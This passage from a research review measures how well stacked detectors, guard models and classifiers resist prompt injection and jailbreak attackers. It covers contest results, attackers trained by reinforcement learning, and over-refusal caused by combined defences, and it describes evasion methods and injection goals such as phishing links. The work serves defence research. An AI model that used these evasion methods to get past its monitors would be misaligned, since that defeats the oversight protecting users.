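The contest's detectors were Microsoft's text classifier Prompt Shield, the activation probe TaskTracker, and a language model judge. A fourth defence, spotlighting, marks outside text with special characters and tells the assistant not to obey it. In the combined setting, an email had to beat all four. Each challenge used one of two assistants, the open model Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

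Abdelnabi and colleagues measure a challenge's difficulty by the share of attempting teams that eventually solved it, since teams made very different numbers of submissions. For the first phase, they give these shares for the level in which attackers had to use an email to steal a budget figure from another message, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. For the second phase, the available figures are counts of teams on a leaderboard. The leaderboard is undated, but it lists detectors that the organisers introduced in that phase. It covers whichever of the phase's two levels seems easier, with only two emails in the assistant's input.

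| Defence | Phase 1, share of teams | Phase 2, teams on Phi-3 | Phase 2, teams on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 23 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker (one version in phase 1, three in phase 2) | 44.0% | 13 to 19 | 3 to 5 |
| Language model judge | 31.8% | 6 | 3 |
| All together | 16.6% | 3 | 0 |

In the first phase, teams' success rate against the full stack was about half their rate against its best single defence. If a team's chances against the four defences had been independent, 4.4% of teams would have beaten all four. The actual rate was almost four times that. Skill probably explains part of the gap, because a team good enough to beat the judge is also likely to beat a weaker classifier. The teams that attempted the full stack may also have been stronger than average.

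Two of the winning teams from the first phase said that an email that got past the judge usually got past Prompt Shield and TaskTracker too, without changes. Spotlighting needed a different approach. A third team built its attack on the full stack one defence at a time, starting with the judge and then adding whatever each remaining defence required. Against attackers like these, most of the stack's protection came from the judge. The other two detectors added little, which agrees with the results from the replayed emails.

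The defences also differed in how many attempts it took to beat them. Teams that eventually succeeded had first failed an average of 89 times against the text classifier, 159 times against TaskTracker and 506 times against the judge. The number of failures varied enormously, and these averages exclude teams that never succeeded. They also cover only the attempts before a first success, and the next success can take far fewer. One winning team reported that, once it had a structure that worked, about one in 10 to 15 variants written by a language model succeeded.

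Some evidence suggests that getting past a detector weakens an attack. In the first phase, 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged made the assistant call the email tool, compared with only 4% of those that nothing flagged. If the changes that help an attack evade detection also make it less likely to persuade the assistant, a stack provides some protection that miss rates alone don't measure. But this comparison exaggerates the effect, because participants sometimes sent harmless messages to see how a detector would react, and the unflagged group also includes every submission to the spotlighting challenges, which had no detector.

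### The second phase

Nobody beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase, at either level. This is the best result for a stack against human attackers who knew what defenses they faced. Before that phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues updated the text classifier, ran TaskTracker on newer models, and rewrote the judge's instructions after studying the emails that had fooled it. They also removed special formatting tokens from the input, added defensive instructions to the system prompt, and blocked attacks that had succeeded in the first phase, along with paraphrases of them.

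These changes were all made at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The second phase was also shorter and had fewer submissions, and one prize-winning team entered with only six days left. Three teams beat the full stack on Phi-3, so the detectors could be bypassed. GPT-4o-mini was itself harder to manipulate, so the failure to beat the full stack on that model may be due as much to the model as to the detectors.

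Attackers had adapted too, and two of the first-phase detectors caught a smaller share of the second-phase emails. The original text classifier caught 60% of the tool-triggering emails from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second, and the judge's rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%. TaskTracker's rate rose from 76% to 90%. It's hard to know why, but the text that teams wrote to evade a better classifier may have disturbed the assistant's activations more. If so, a probe and a text classifier would complement each other under attack better than their overlap on older emails suggests.

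Abdelnabi and colleagues tested how often the stack flagged ordinary mail by running it on 1,000 real emails from the public Enron archive. The text classifier flagged none of them, the judge flagged 5.0%, and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. Together the detectors flagged 10%, which the researchers consider too many for deployment without further calibration. A stack tuned to flag fewer emails would have been easier for the contestants to evade.

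### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Search-based attacks start from scratch for each new target. An attacker can instead train a language model to write injections, so that most of the computation happens once and later attacks need little. But a strong defence blocks nearly everything an untrained attack model writes. If every attempt in a batch fails, none is better than the others, and training can't improve the model. RL-Hammer, one of the first methods of this kind, works around this by training the attack model against an undefended model and the defended one at the same time.

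Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, changed the attacker's training to keep its attempts varied while successes are rare and to give each rare success more weight. The attacker is told only whether an attempt succeeded. It trained on 100 question-answering examples, using 15,000 queries to the defended system, and was then tested on 13 different datasets with ten attempts per case.

Yin and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each defence. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the injections were instructions to do things like insert a phishing link, advertise a product or pretend that a server had failed. The figures below are averages over the 13 datasets.

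| Defence | Fixed template | Trained attacker, one try | Trained attacker, ten tries | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 89% | 96% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 82% | 92% | 72% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 52% | 63% | 55% |

All of these detectors look useful against the fixed template, but PromptArmor made no difference against the trained attacker, and Prompt Guard and PIGuard made very little.

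DataSentinel looks like an exception on average, mostly because it blocked harmless text as well as attacks in long documents. In one task that involved finding a passage, attack success dropped to 2%, but accuracy without any attack dropped from 100% to 8%. On the four datasets with short texts, it barely affected ordinary accuracy, but a single attempt by the trained attacker succeeded 77% to 91% of the time.

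An attacker's success can depend heavily on how it is trained. In a test on a smaller version of Meta SecAlign, with the same starting model and the same examples, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an attacker that succeeded 5% of the time. RL-Hammer reached 48%, using twice as many training queries, and PISmith reached 87%. A developer who had tried only the first method could have truthfully reported that the defence withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

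To learn from attacks that rarely succeed, Chen and colleagues' AutoInject uses a second language model to compare each new attempt with the best one so far and estimate which is closer to working. Even two failures therefore provide some information. AutoInject used at most 260 queries per scenario, about a third of the maximum for the search by Nasr and colleagues, and a much smaller model to write the attempts. When data on the user's own task is available, it also rewards attempts that let that task finish normally, which would make an attack harder to notice.

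Most of AutoInject's targets were models without a separate detector. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Chen and colleagues accessed through a service that places Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails in front of it. On 144 banking scenarios, AutoInject succeeded 12.6% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the best fixed template. They think the filter probably explains the low rate. They may be right, but they didn't run the same attack without the filter, and Claude may have resisted most of these injections by itself.

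Their other comparisons show that an attack's success rate depends on the attacker's resources as well as the defence. They rebuilt the search by Nasr and colleagues, whose code isn't public, but used a small model to write the attempts, gave it no view of the assistant's text and limited it to 260 queries. Against GPT-5-nano on banking tasks, this reduced search succeeded 13.9% of the time and AutoInject 36.6%. Against the large Meta SecAlign, AutoInject succeeded in 7 of 32 difficult scenarios (22%), while the original search had succeeded in 96% of its own, more varied set.

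### What a stack would do to a trained attacker

Neither study rewarded an attacker for evading several detectors at once. Yin and colleagues attacked the detectors separately, and AutoInject's reward has no term for a detector. But PISmith wouldn't need a new objective to attack a stack of detectors. Its reward is 1 if the attack achieves its aim and 0 if it doesn't, so under a veto rule, where any one detector can block an attack, a blocked attack scores 0.

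Adding a detector would change how often the attacker succeeds early in training. PISmith makes 15 attempts per case before each update. If 1% of an untrained attacker's attempts succeed, about 14% of those batches contain at least one success to learn from. If a second detector cuts the success rate to 0.1%, only about 1.5% of batches do. An added detector could therefore slow training greatly or prevent it from starting, though it would hinder an attacker who had already learned to beat the stack much less. RL-Hammer's remedy of practising on an easier target alongside the hard one seems likely to work here too.

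### Defences that passed their own adaptive tests

Developers now often test their detectors against some kind of adaptive attack, and several report that their detector held up. Interpreting these results requires knowing what the attacker was trying to achieve, how long it tried, and which part of the system it attacked.

DataSentinel is the clearest case, because it passed its developers' tests and then, unchanged, failed against an attacker with a better objective.

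PromptArmor's developers also tested it with an automated attack, but Nasr and colleagues cite this test among those that typically aren't tailored to the defence. The trained attacker in the table above succeeded as often against PromptArmor as against no defence. Other language model judges may be stronger, since PromptArmor is only as good as the model and prompt behind it. The judge in LLMail-Inject was the hardest single detector for human attackers to beat, but it had instructions written for its particular email assistant, which a general-purpose detector lacks.

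PIShield, which had the lowest miss rate in its developers' own comparison, is harder to assess. Its developers assume a white-box attacker, a stronger threat than the contestants or the trained attackers posed. It might plausibly resist adaptive attacks because it reads a model's internal activations, which an injection presumably has to affect in order to work.

However, DataSentinel had an equally plausible reason, and an attacker still found text that satisfied both conditions. PIShield's final step is a logistic regression, so an attacker with the weights can lower its smooth score while also pushing the assistant towards the malicious task. Nasr et al., Yin et al. and Chen et al. did not test PIShield. Until independent researchers run that joint attack with a large budget, PIShield's low miss rate is as unproven against such attacks as DataSentinel's was before October 2025.

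## How much protection remains when the whole stack is attacked?

Researchers have mostly attacked injection detectors one at a time, so it is hard to tell from their results how much a whole stack protects. To measure this for jailbreak defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven. They attacked each defence separately, then attacked several pairs and the whole stack.

### The stack and the attacker

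The stack protected Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model on purpose, because they could study how defences fail together only if the defences sometimes failed. The stack had seven members:

- A likelihood filter blocks text that the model finds improbable, such as strings of gibberish.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for odd text without using a model.
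- A guard model with 8 billion parameters judges prompts and replies against a safety policy.
- A middle-layer probe and an early-layer probe each read the chat model's activations.
- A refusal-priming prompt is a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse.
- A perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the user's prompt, changes some characters in each, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

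Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the anomaly statistic and the probes to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The stack used the veto rule.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each defence against an attacker trying to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The attacker knew which defence it faced and started from prompts that had already beaten the undefended model. It then ran an automated search over fluent wordings, testing a median of 720 versions of each request. Another language model judged whether the replies were harmful. They ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per defence.

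With no defence, 74% of attempts succeeded. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, and the perturbation aggregator cut it to 65%. Against each of the other five members, the rate was between 72% and 75%, too close to the undefended rate to show any effect.

### Three meanings of failing together

Researchers can mean different things when they say that two defences fail together. Suppose a stack has a filter for odd-looking text and a guard model that classifies text by its meaning, and the attacker has ten harmful requests.

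The attacker might first attack each defence alone, writing new prompts for each. Suppose they get six requests past the filter and six past the guard, and five of the requests are the same. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this overlap behaviour-level co-vulnerability. Those five requests can get past each defence, but with different prompts. The guard may easily detect the harm in a smoothly worded prompt that gets past the filter.

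A researcher can measure prompt-level co-failure by giving both defences the same prompts. If one prompt out of ten gets past both, the joint miss rate, which the joint-miss formula describes, is 10%.

Finally, the attacker can target the filter and guard together. Suppose this succeeds for four requests. That is the residual attack success, which a deployer needs to know. The attacker may find prompts that get past both defences even if most of the earlier prompts failed against one of them. They may also find that prompts that get past the filter tend to alert the guard. In this example, the overlaps of five requests and one prompt would both have predicted the four successes poorly.

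These quantities are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that in an earlier version of their study they described defences as failing "on the same inputs", although the inputs were different.

### Do the same requests get past different defences?

Among the 15 pairs of members that exclude the guard, φ for behaviour-level co-vulnerability ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Alotaibi and Ahmed found similar agreement, an average φ of 0.620, between runs of the same attack on the model with no defence, so the overlap may not come from weaknesses that the members share. If each run succeeds on 74 of 100 requests, a φ of 0.620 means that two runs would both succeed on about 67, compared with 55 if their successes were independent.

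Five of the 15 pairs had a φ above this baseline, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons used to compute the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair clearly exceeded it. Without the baseline, a researcher might have concluded that the two probes, which had the highest φ, share a blind spot because they read the same network.

Much of the agreement arises because some requests are easy to get answered and others are hard, whatever the defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A different statistical model attributed 83% of the agreement to how difficult the requests were. Knight and Leveson suspected the same effect in independently written programs.

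The 95% intervals for individual pairs of defences had a median width of 0.343, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate overlap in their failures. Its results are therefore not evidence that the defences fail independently.

A low φ does not necessarily mean that two detectors are diverse, because unequal attack success rates limit how high φ can go. The six pairs that include the guard all had a φ of 0.110 or less, but for the guard and the likelihood filter, 0.110 is about the maximum possible. Nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter when the filter was attacked.

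Errors in judging the responses could have affected these comparisons. The language model used as a grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found that the attack had succeeded in 167 of those. One of the researchers labelled 618 of the most difficult or doubtful responses by hand. With these labels, none of the 15 pairs was above the baseline. The researcher counted more successes than the graders did, so the attack success rates may be slightly too low. Such errors are far too small to explain the guard's drop from 74% to 3%, but they make small differences between the other members unreliable.

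### Defences that change nothing

To measure prompt-level co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from one run of each attack, including the attack on the undefended model, and gave all 800 to every member.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Replies identical to the undefended model's | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
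| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven members changed almost nothing. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe each had a φ of 1 with no defence at all, so neither had any effect. This is why they also had a φ of exactly 1 with each other, which would normally suggest that they share every weakness.

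These detectors can block other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in an optimised string of gibberish, but none of the fluent ones. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts optimised against it. The search had lowered the probe's scores for those prompts so far that even the highest was well below the threshold. A detector can therefore be accurate on ordinary harmful text and still block nothing when the stack is attacked.

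A detector adds a real condition for an attacker to satisfy only if it would block some of the prompts that the attacker wants to use. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that detectors with independent mechanisms give an attacker more conditions to satisfy at once, and that this is strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one detector. But the token-anomaly statistic, which had the most unusual mechanism in this stack because it involved no model, blocked only seven of 800 prompts.

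The shared prompts also show that a high transfer rate can be misleading. Attack success depended heavily on which member received a prompt and hardly at all on which member the prompt had originally targeted. Prompts developed against the likelihood filter, for example, succeeded 68% of the time against both that filter and the early-layer probe, but they succeeded just as often against the undefended model. The matching rates are therefore not evidence that the attack transferred from one defence to the other.

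### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked all the members at once. Because the guard blocked nearly everything, they also tested the other six members without it. The table compares the results with a prediction based on the separate attacks, in which a request counts as successful only if the attacker had beaten every member on it.

| Stack | Predicted success | Best single member | Success against the stack |
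|---|---|---|---|
| All seven members | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Six members, without the guard | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Both probes | 67% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the guard alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six members added anything.

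Without the guard, stacking helped a little. The six members together let through 57.3% of attempts, 7.4 percentage points less than the best member alone. The predicted improvement was 17.4 points, so more than half of the expected benefit disappeared when the attacker targeted the whole stack.

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. This is weak evidence against stacking, because each pair included at least one defence that had no measurable effect by itself. Only the guard and the perturbation aggregator reduced attack success when tested alone, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack those two as a pair. Their results show that adding an ineffective defence to another one doesn't help, but they don't show how much two effective defences would reduce attack success together.

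The predictions were too optimistic for every stack where the test could detect a difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between members, but chance must explain part of it. The attacker's search is partly random, so it sometimes fails on a request that it could have got answered. When the undefended model is attacked twice, each attack succeeds on about 74 of 100 requests, but only about 67 requests succeed both times. Treating those two runs as tests of two defences would therefore predict 67% success against the pair, even though there is no defence. The same gap appears for the likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic, which barely changed anything and so can hardly have interacted. A prediction based on six separate searches is more likely to lose a request by chance.

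### A second attacker

The guard looked far better than the other members only against one kind of attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate attacks with a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attacker tried a median of 24 versions per request, one-thirtieth as many as the first attacker.

The table gives both success rates. The last column, derived from the study's counts, gives the share of attempts on which at least one attacker succeeded.

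| Safeguard | First attacker | Second attacker | Either attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 76% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 77% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 78% |

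The second attacker got past the guard six times as often as the first, despite a much smaller budget. It reworded the request until the guard classified it as harmless, while the first attacker changed only the surrounding text.

The guard made little difference against the second attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of this attacker's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no defence. The refusal-priming prompt, which was useless against the first attacker, cut the second attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer who tested against only one of these attackers would have kept the wrong member of the stack if the real attacker behaved like the other.

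A determined attacker would try both methods. Against that combination, the guard still reduced attack success from 76% to 21%, while the refusal-priming prompt made no difference. The guard is still by far the most useful part of the stack, but an attacker can succeed much more often than its 3% miss rate suggests. The 2.3% success rate against the full stack depends on the guard blocking the same kind of attack, so it may also be too low for an attacker with more than one method.

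### A model that refuses more readily

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama-2-7B, a model of similar size and age with much stronger safety training. The first attacker succeeded 14.7% of the time with no defence and 1.3% with the guard. It never beat the seven-member stack in 300 attempts.

The other six members together let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% expected from the separate attacks. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so on this model stacking six members was no better than using that one.

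Successes were now so rare that the baseline for φ became unstable, with estimates ranging from 0.171 to 0.504. After only two runs of the attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have reported that no pair exceeded the baseline, but that result did not hold after the third run.

The Llama-2 results also show why the number of blocked prompts is a poor measure of protection. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared attack prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so attack outcomes on individual prompts were almost the same with and without the probe (φ = 0.965).

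Comparisons with the undefended rate can also mislead. An attack on the perturbation aggregator succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 15% for the attack on the model alone. The aggregator did not necessarily make the model that much weaker, because the search against it had found much stronger prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried those prompts on the undefended model, 42% worked. Against the aggregator, 53% worked, a difference that could be due to chance.

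### The same kind of stack against ordinary attacks

Stacks look much more effective against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations of 15 defences against five attacks chosen for their success against undefended models. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, Prompt Guard reduced attack success by 54% on average and WildGuard, a larger guard model, by 80%. Together they reduced it by 87%, and adding a third guard raised this to 94%. The largest stack the paper recommends, with six defences, reached 97%.

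These gains also carried over to newer models. On GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Luo and Han's recommended combinations reduced attack success by 85% to 100% while refusing 1% to 8% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Every detector in these stacks had attacks it could block, unlike most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's detectors under adaptive attack. A deployer worried mainly about people who copy published jailbreaks could reasonably take this as evidence for stacking. But Luo and Han acknowledge that their selection of attacks may have missed some that target particular defences.

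McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, attacked a pipeline with one filter on the model's input and another on its output. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, the best ordinary attack succeeded 0% of the time, but an attacker who could see which component had blocked each attempt succeeded 71% of the time. An attack prepared on a substitute pipeline succeeded 33% of the time, although the researchers chose its parts by testing them on the real filters. They had let the defence refuse 15% of harmless requests, more than most products could tolerate. They recommend concealing which component blocked a request, keeping the filters and closely related models private, and testing stacks with attacks designed to pass every layer.

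### Harmless requests

To measure how their stack affected ordinary users, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones. They counted any failure to answer as a refusal, whether a filter blocked the prompt or the model declined it. Vicuna alone refused 8%. With just one defense from the stack added, the rate was 39% for the refusal-priming prompt, 26% for the guard and for the middle-layer probe, 20% for the perturbation aggregator and 15% for the early-layer probe. The two simple text filters added no refusals.

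When these defences were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The stack refused 83%, including every prompt that any member had refused and 23 that no member had refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90%, but the stack refused all but two.

These rates do not apply to everyday traffic, because both sets contain harmless requests that look suspicious. Even so, the six-member stack performed poorly, refusing 82% of the matched harmless prompts while letting through 57.3% of the attacks.

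If the defences had refused harmless prompts independently of one another, the separate tests would have predicted that the stack would refuse 81% of them, not 60%. The defences therefore rejected many of the same harmless prompts, which should have reduced the stack's total refusals. But combining the defences caused extra refusals that more than offset this reduction.

Alotaibi and Ahmed trace the extra refusals to members of the stack that change what the model reads or writes. A filter that only inspects a prompt can't make another filter refuse it. But the refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the perturbation aggregator changes the user's text. When both are in the stack, the model answers altered text under altered instructions, a combination that neither produces alone.

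The priming prompt makes the model quicker to refuse in general. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. They separated a model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, d′, from its willingness to refuse, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. The average c was 0.55 with prompts that encouraged answers and 0.30 with prompts that encouraged refusal, and c was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. The prompts affected d′ much less.

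Lowering c makes the model refuse more often without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which d′ measures. With d′ fixed at 2.35, close to the averages in that study, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the refusal rate from 73% to 81% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones.

The aggregator then runs the more cautious model on damaged text. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which introduced this method, returns a compliant reply only if more than half of the altered copies get one. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that changing characters can make an ordinary request unintelligible to the model.

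A made-up example shows how these effects can combine. Suppose the model answers a certain harmless prompt even with the refusal-priming instructions. Under the normal instructions, it has a 10% chance of refusing each damaged copy. If the four copies are independent and a tie counts as a refusal, the aggregator refuses the prompt only 5% of the time. Now suppose the priming instructions lead the model to treat damaged text as suspicious, which raises the chance of refusal to 50% per copy. The aggregator then refuses the prompt 69% of the time. Someone who tested the two defences separately would probably have seen the model answer the prompt in both tests.

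On Llama-2, no comparison was possible because the undefended model already refused half of the matched harmless prompts. With the full stack, it refused all of them.

### What applies to prompt injection

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested single-prompt jailbreaks on two small models from 2023, with the seven members in one fixed order. They stress that reordering the members would make a different system. Results could also differ with stronger models. Luo and Han found in pilot runs that the best commercial models already resisted nearly all of their attacks, which would leave few successes to compare.

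Prompt injection attackers can rewrite their text for each detector, so testing each detector separately can show which goals attackers can reach against it, but not how often they would get past the whole stack.

The strength of a prompt injection detector also depends on the attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that PIGuard blocked every static injection in a test with GPT-4o mini as the assistant, but an adaptive attack succeeded 28% of the time. A stack that contains PIGuard probably doesn't have a fixed level of protection either.

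Inactive detectors are probably common in prompt injection stacks too. Developers set detectors to raise few false alarms, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did. The classifiers Biswas tested at such a setting missed most naturally worded injections. Comparing a stack with an undefended control would reveal detectors that make no difference.

At least one such comparison exists for a complete product. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, covering prompt injection while the model operated a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards together helped, but these figures don't show how much each one contributed.

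Measuring how much a stack helps against prompt injection requires a new experiment. Injections are harder to recognise than harmful requests, so an injection stack may not have one detector that dominates the way the guard dominated this stack. In that case, combining several moderately effective detectors might help more than it did here. However, those detectors might all miss the same naturally worded injections.

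Difficulty could also play a different role in prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a request is hard mainly because the model tends to refuse it. An assistant usually doesn't refuse to send an email, so an injection may be hard for other reasons, such as how poorly it fits the user's task. Yang measured how difficulty affects agent actions, but without an adaptive attacker.

A stack of detectors that only read the input should cause fewer extra refusals. The number could rise again if the deployer adds a layer that rewrites outside text, marks it with special characters or gives the assistant defensive instructions. A legitimate document that passes each safeguard alone might then fail when they run together.

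Until someone runs these tests, estimates for injection stacks can depend heavily on guesses. In a simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), an attacker with ten attempts beat a stack 86.5% of the time if its detector's catch rate stayed at 60%. Under an earlier assumption that the detector got weaker under attack, the attacker won 99.8% of the time. The paper notes that nobody had measured the detector's actual catch rate.

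## What makes a stack harder to beat?

In the seven-member jailbreak stack, most of the defences blocked almost nothing the attacker wanted to send, so combining them achieved little. Deployers can try to strengthen a stack by showing the detectors different information, using stronger detectors, training them against attackers who adapt, or giving attackers less feedback. They can also limit what the assistant may do after it reads untrusted text, which protects the assistant even if every detector misses the attack.

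### Different views of the same page

Pattern rules and language model judges missed largely different actions in Yang's static test, while training image classifiers to differ gave only modest protection. A deployer can also keep the same model and change the page format it reads. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark that can be used to compare formats. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites that a browser agent had visited. Each page comes as HTML source code, Markdown (text with light formatting), an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers build for screen readers) and a screenshot.

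The researchers asked 16 models to look for injections in the three text views of 9,175 test pairs. For GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the published detection rates imply roughly this split:

| Views in which the model flagged the attack | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| All three | 50% |
| Two | 21% |
| One | 16% |
| None | 12% |

GPT-OSS caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% in at least one of its three views. The same comparison for DeepSeek V3.1 showed a gain of 9.4 percentage points. If GPT-OSS's misses in the three views had been independent, only 2.6% of attacks would have got past all three, but 12% did. By Yang's measure, the three views were worth about 1.7 independent detectors, slightly more than the 1.47 for three judges from one vendor, though the two tests used different attacks.

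The extra detection also raises the number of false alarms. GPT-OSS flagged 15% of clean pages in Markdown and 35% in the accessibility tree, so a veto rule across the views would flag at least 35%. Making the detector more sensitive on a single view might have achieved some of the same gain.

Chen and colleagues kept only injections that appeared in every view, so the differences in detection came from how the model read the same instruction in different surroundings. Switching from HTML to Markdown hardly affected detection of blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions, but it lowered detection of several subtler kinds of attack by 14 to 16 points. Extra views should help more when an instruction appears in only one of them, as with text drawn inside an image, but this benchmark excludes such cases.

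BrowseSafe-Adapt, the benchmark's adaptive version, starts with one of the original injections. If that injection fails, a language model rewrites it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded against seven agents 0.5% to 4.0% of the time. With rewriting, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

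Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which was more accurate than every general-purpose model in the static test. They then repeated the adaptive attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with this detector in front of it.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
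| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average number of attempts | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, yet it only slowed the attacker. It read only the Markdown view, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detector that read several views would have resisted longer. The extra views might not have helped much, because rewording a visible instruction changes it in every view.

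Asking the same model a different question may add more. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of these the same model had flagged the page when asked only to look for an attack. A second call to the assistant's own model could therefore catch many injections that the model follows in the first. These injections were static, though. An adaptive attacker would look for text that the model follows in one call and fails to flag in the other, much as attackers did with DataSentinel and MELON.

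### Stronger members

One guard model provided nearly all the protection in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which suggests improving the best detector before adding weaker ones. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took this approach to jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. They then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

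The system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier updates its score after every token and can stop a reply partway through. An attacker might ask for the answer in a private code that this classifier can't understand, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests to set up such a code. This follows Littlewood and Strigini's advice to make each layer strong against the attacks most likely to pass the others.

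Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six with similar detail to that model's.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It reduced the success of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, but those attempts came from an automated test set and did not adapt to the classifiers. The two best-known results therefore come from different systems, with human attackers testing the prototype and a static test used for the later version. When Anthropic opened a public demonstration in February 2025, four participants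 passed all eight levels, one of them using a single method for every level.

The first human test also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One participant seemed to have beaten the system because of this error. A stack therefore also depends on the surrounding software acting on a detector's decision in time.

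Anthropic's successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The earlier output classifier evaluated only the reply, so an attacker could make a harmful answer look innocent out of context. Classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The system also combines a probe of the model's activations with a separate classifier. It uses about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the full conversation classifier on all traffic, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, it gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a forbidden field.

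This is good evidence that a few well-made detectors can resist skilled people for a long time with tolerable downsides. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because Anthropic's classifiers guard a narrow range of dangerous subjects that a written list can describe fairly well. An equivalent list for injections would have to specify who may ask the assistant for what, since the request itself is often harmless.

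### Detectors trained against an adapting attacker

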